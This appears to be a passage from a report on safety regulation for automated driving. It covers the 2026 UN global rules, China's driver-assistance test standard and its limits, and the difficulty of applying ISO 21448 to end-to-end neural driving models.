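**Automated driving systems.** *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that UNECE adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026. The regulation does not itself approve any car. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the underlying agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules.

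Regulation 185 passed the same UN forum in June, but countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and only objections from more than a fifth of them would block the regulation (United Nations, 2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN sessions. The manufacturer also has to describe the operational design domain, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The low-sun problem would therefore appear in the taxi's safety case, and an authority would judge whether its argument is sound.

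GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed UN interpretation, compares the system with a competent and careful human driver and leaves the manufacturer to explain how it applies that idea. A careful driver slows down when they can't see the lane edge, so an automated taxi that kept going at 50 km/h and drifted would be hard to defend by this measure, even if its average crash rate were low.

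### China's tests for rain, fog and darkness

China's rules for Level 2 systems have more fixed tests. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) describes track tests, road tests and a review of documents. The standard is GB 47955-2026 (Gasgoo, *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 2026).

The details come from the September 2025 draft. *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (全国汽车标准化技术委员会, 2025), the drafting notes from China's automotive standards committee, explains it clause by clause. The draft's limits on sideways acceleration in normal lane keeping are almost the same as the UN limits, so it also permits a slow steering bias.

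The draft for navigation-assisted systems goes further on visibility, with track tests that check whether the system recognises and responds to the limits of its domain in rain, in fog and between day and night. If a system cannot detect one of its limits, the manufacturer must explain why it is still safe. The drafting notes give the example of a system that is not meant to operate in heavy dust but can't measure visibility. It could instead refuse to activate when something covers its sensors or when it detects too short a stretch of lane line. That rule would probably also help in fog, but it would be less reliable in low sun, when a long shadow can look like a lane line.

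The draft also has SOTIF tests with typical triggering conditions, in which a car meets an overturned vehicle in rain, a vehicle standing at an angle in fog, and another in a tunnel where the light changes suddenly. These tests check whether the car responds to an obstacle, and none has the sun low ahead. In the fault tests, engineers disable a camera or cut a sensor's power, and the car must stay within limits on sideways movement and steering-wheel angle. The draft therefore directly tests how an electrical camera failure affects steering, but not how a camera facing the sun does.

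The tests are few and short by the standard of the 3/r rule. Each track test is run once, so a car that fails in fog half the time still has a 50% chance of passing. The road test lasts 72 hours for each type of road the system can use. If no hazardous event occurs in that time, the result supports only the claim that the rate is below one per 24 hours. Such tests can expose a bad system, but the argument that a system is safe has to come mainly from the manufacturer's documents.

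The draft would also require cars to store data about the system's operation, which should make it easier to find out what steered a car before a crash. This requirement would take effect later, from January 2028 for new models and from January 2029 for already approved models. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports the same periods for full compliance in the April 2026 version.

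GB 44721-2026 requires Level 3 and 4 systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models. TechNode confirms that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Can these frameworks cover an end-to-end model?

ISO 21448's definitions don't require engineers to understand a network's weights. Engineers can list external conditions such as low sun, fog and worn markings, measure how often they occur and test the whole car in them. The taxi example works the same way whether one network or a chain of programs steers. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, also describes the new UN rules as technology-neutral. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a Chinese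 committee published draft guidance in November 2026 on developing end-to-end models and testing systems that use them. The drafts are open for comment until 10 December and would not be mandatory.

Ghalan and colleagues raise the main objection, that the end-to-end models that perform best are the least suited to the listing of failures that these standards assume. With a separate lane detector, an engineer can reason that a faded line may make the detector follow a brighter one nearby, and then test for that. An end-to-end model may respond to any pattern in the image, so its developer has fewer clues about where to look. Testing every combination of conditions doesn't solve this, because ten conditions with three strengths each already give 59,049 combinations, and the worst response may lie between two tested strengths.

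Diagnosis is also harder when a single network turns images into a steering angle. For each triggering condition, the Chinese draft names a possible weakness in perception and another in planning, but such a network has no clear boundary between the two. Its developer may know that low sun causes a bias without knowing whether the model misjudged the lane or planned badly within it. Some end-to-end models output detected lanes and vehicles as intermediate results, which makes diagnosis easier. Applying a rule based on the length of visible lane line also requires such an output or a separate lane detector.

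ISO 21448 still covers end-to-end models despite this objection, because the standard expects some hazardous scenarios to remain unknown. But the evidence is harder to gather. The less a developer can predict from the design, the more the safety argument depends on driving hours, and the hours required grow quickly under the 3/r rule. Formal verification can cover every strength between two images, but so far only for small networks in simulation. A separate check on the car's path is a more practical way to reduce the burden of evidence, because it can stop some errors whose cause nobody has predicted.
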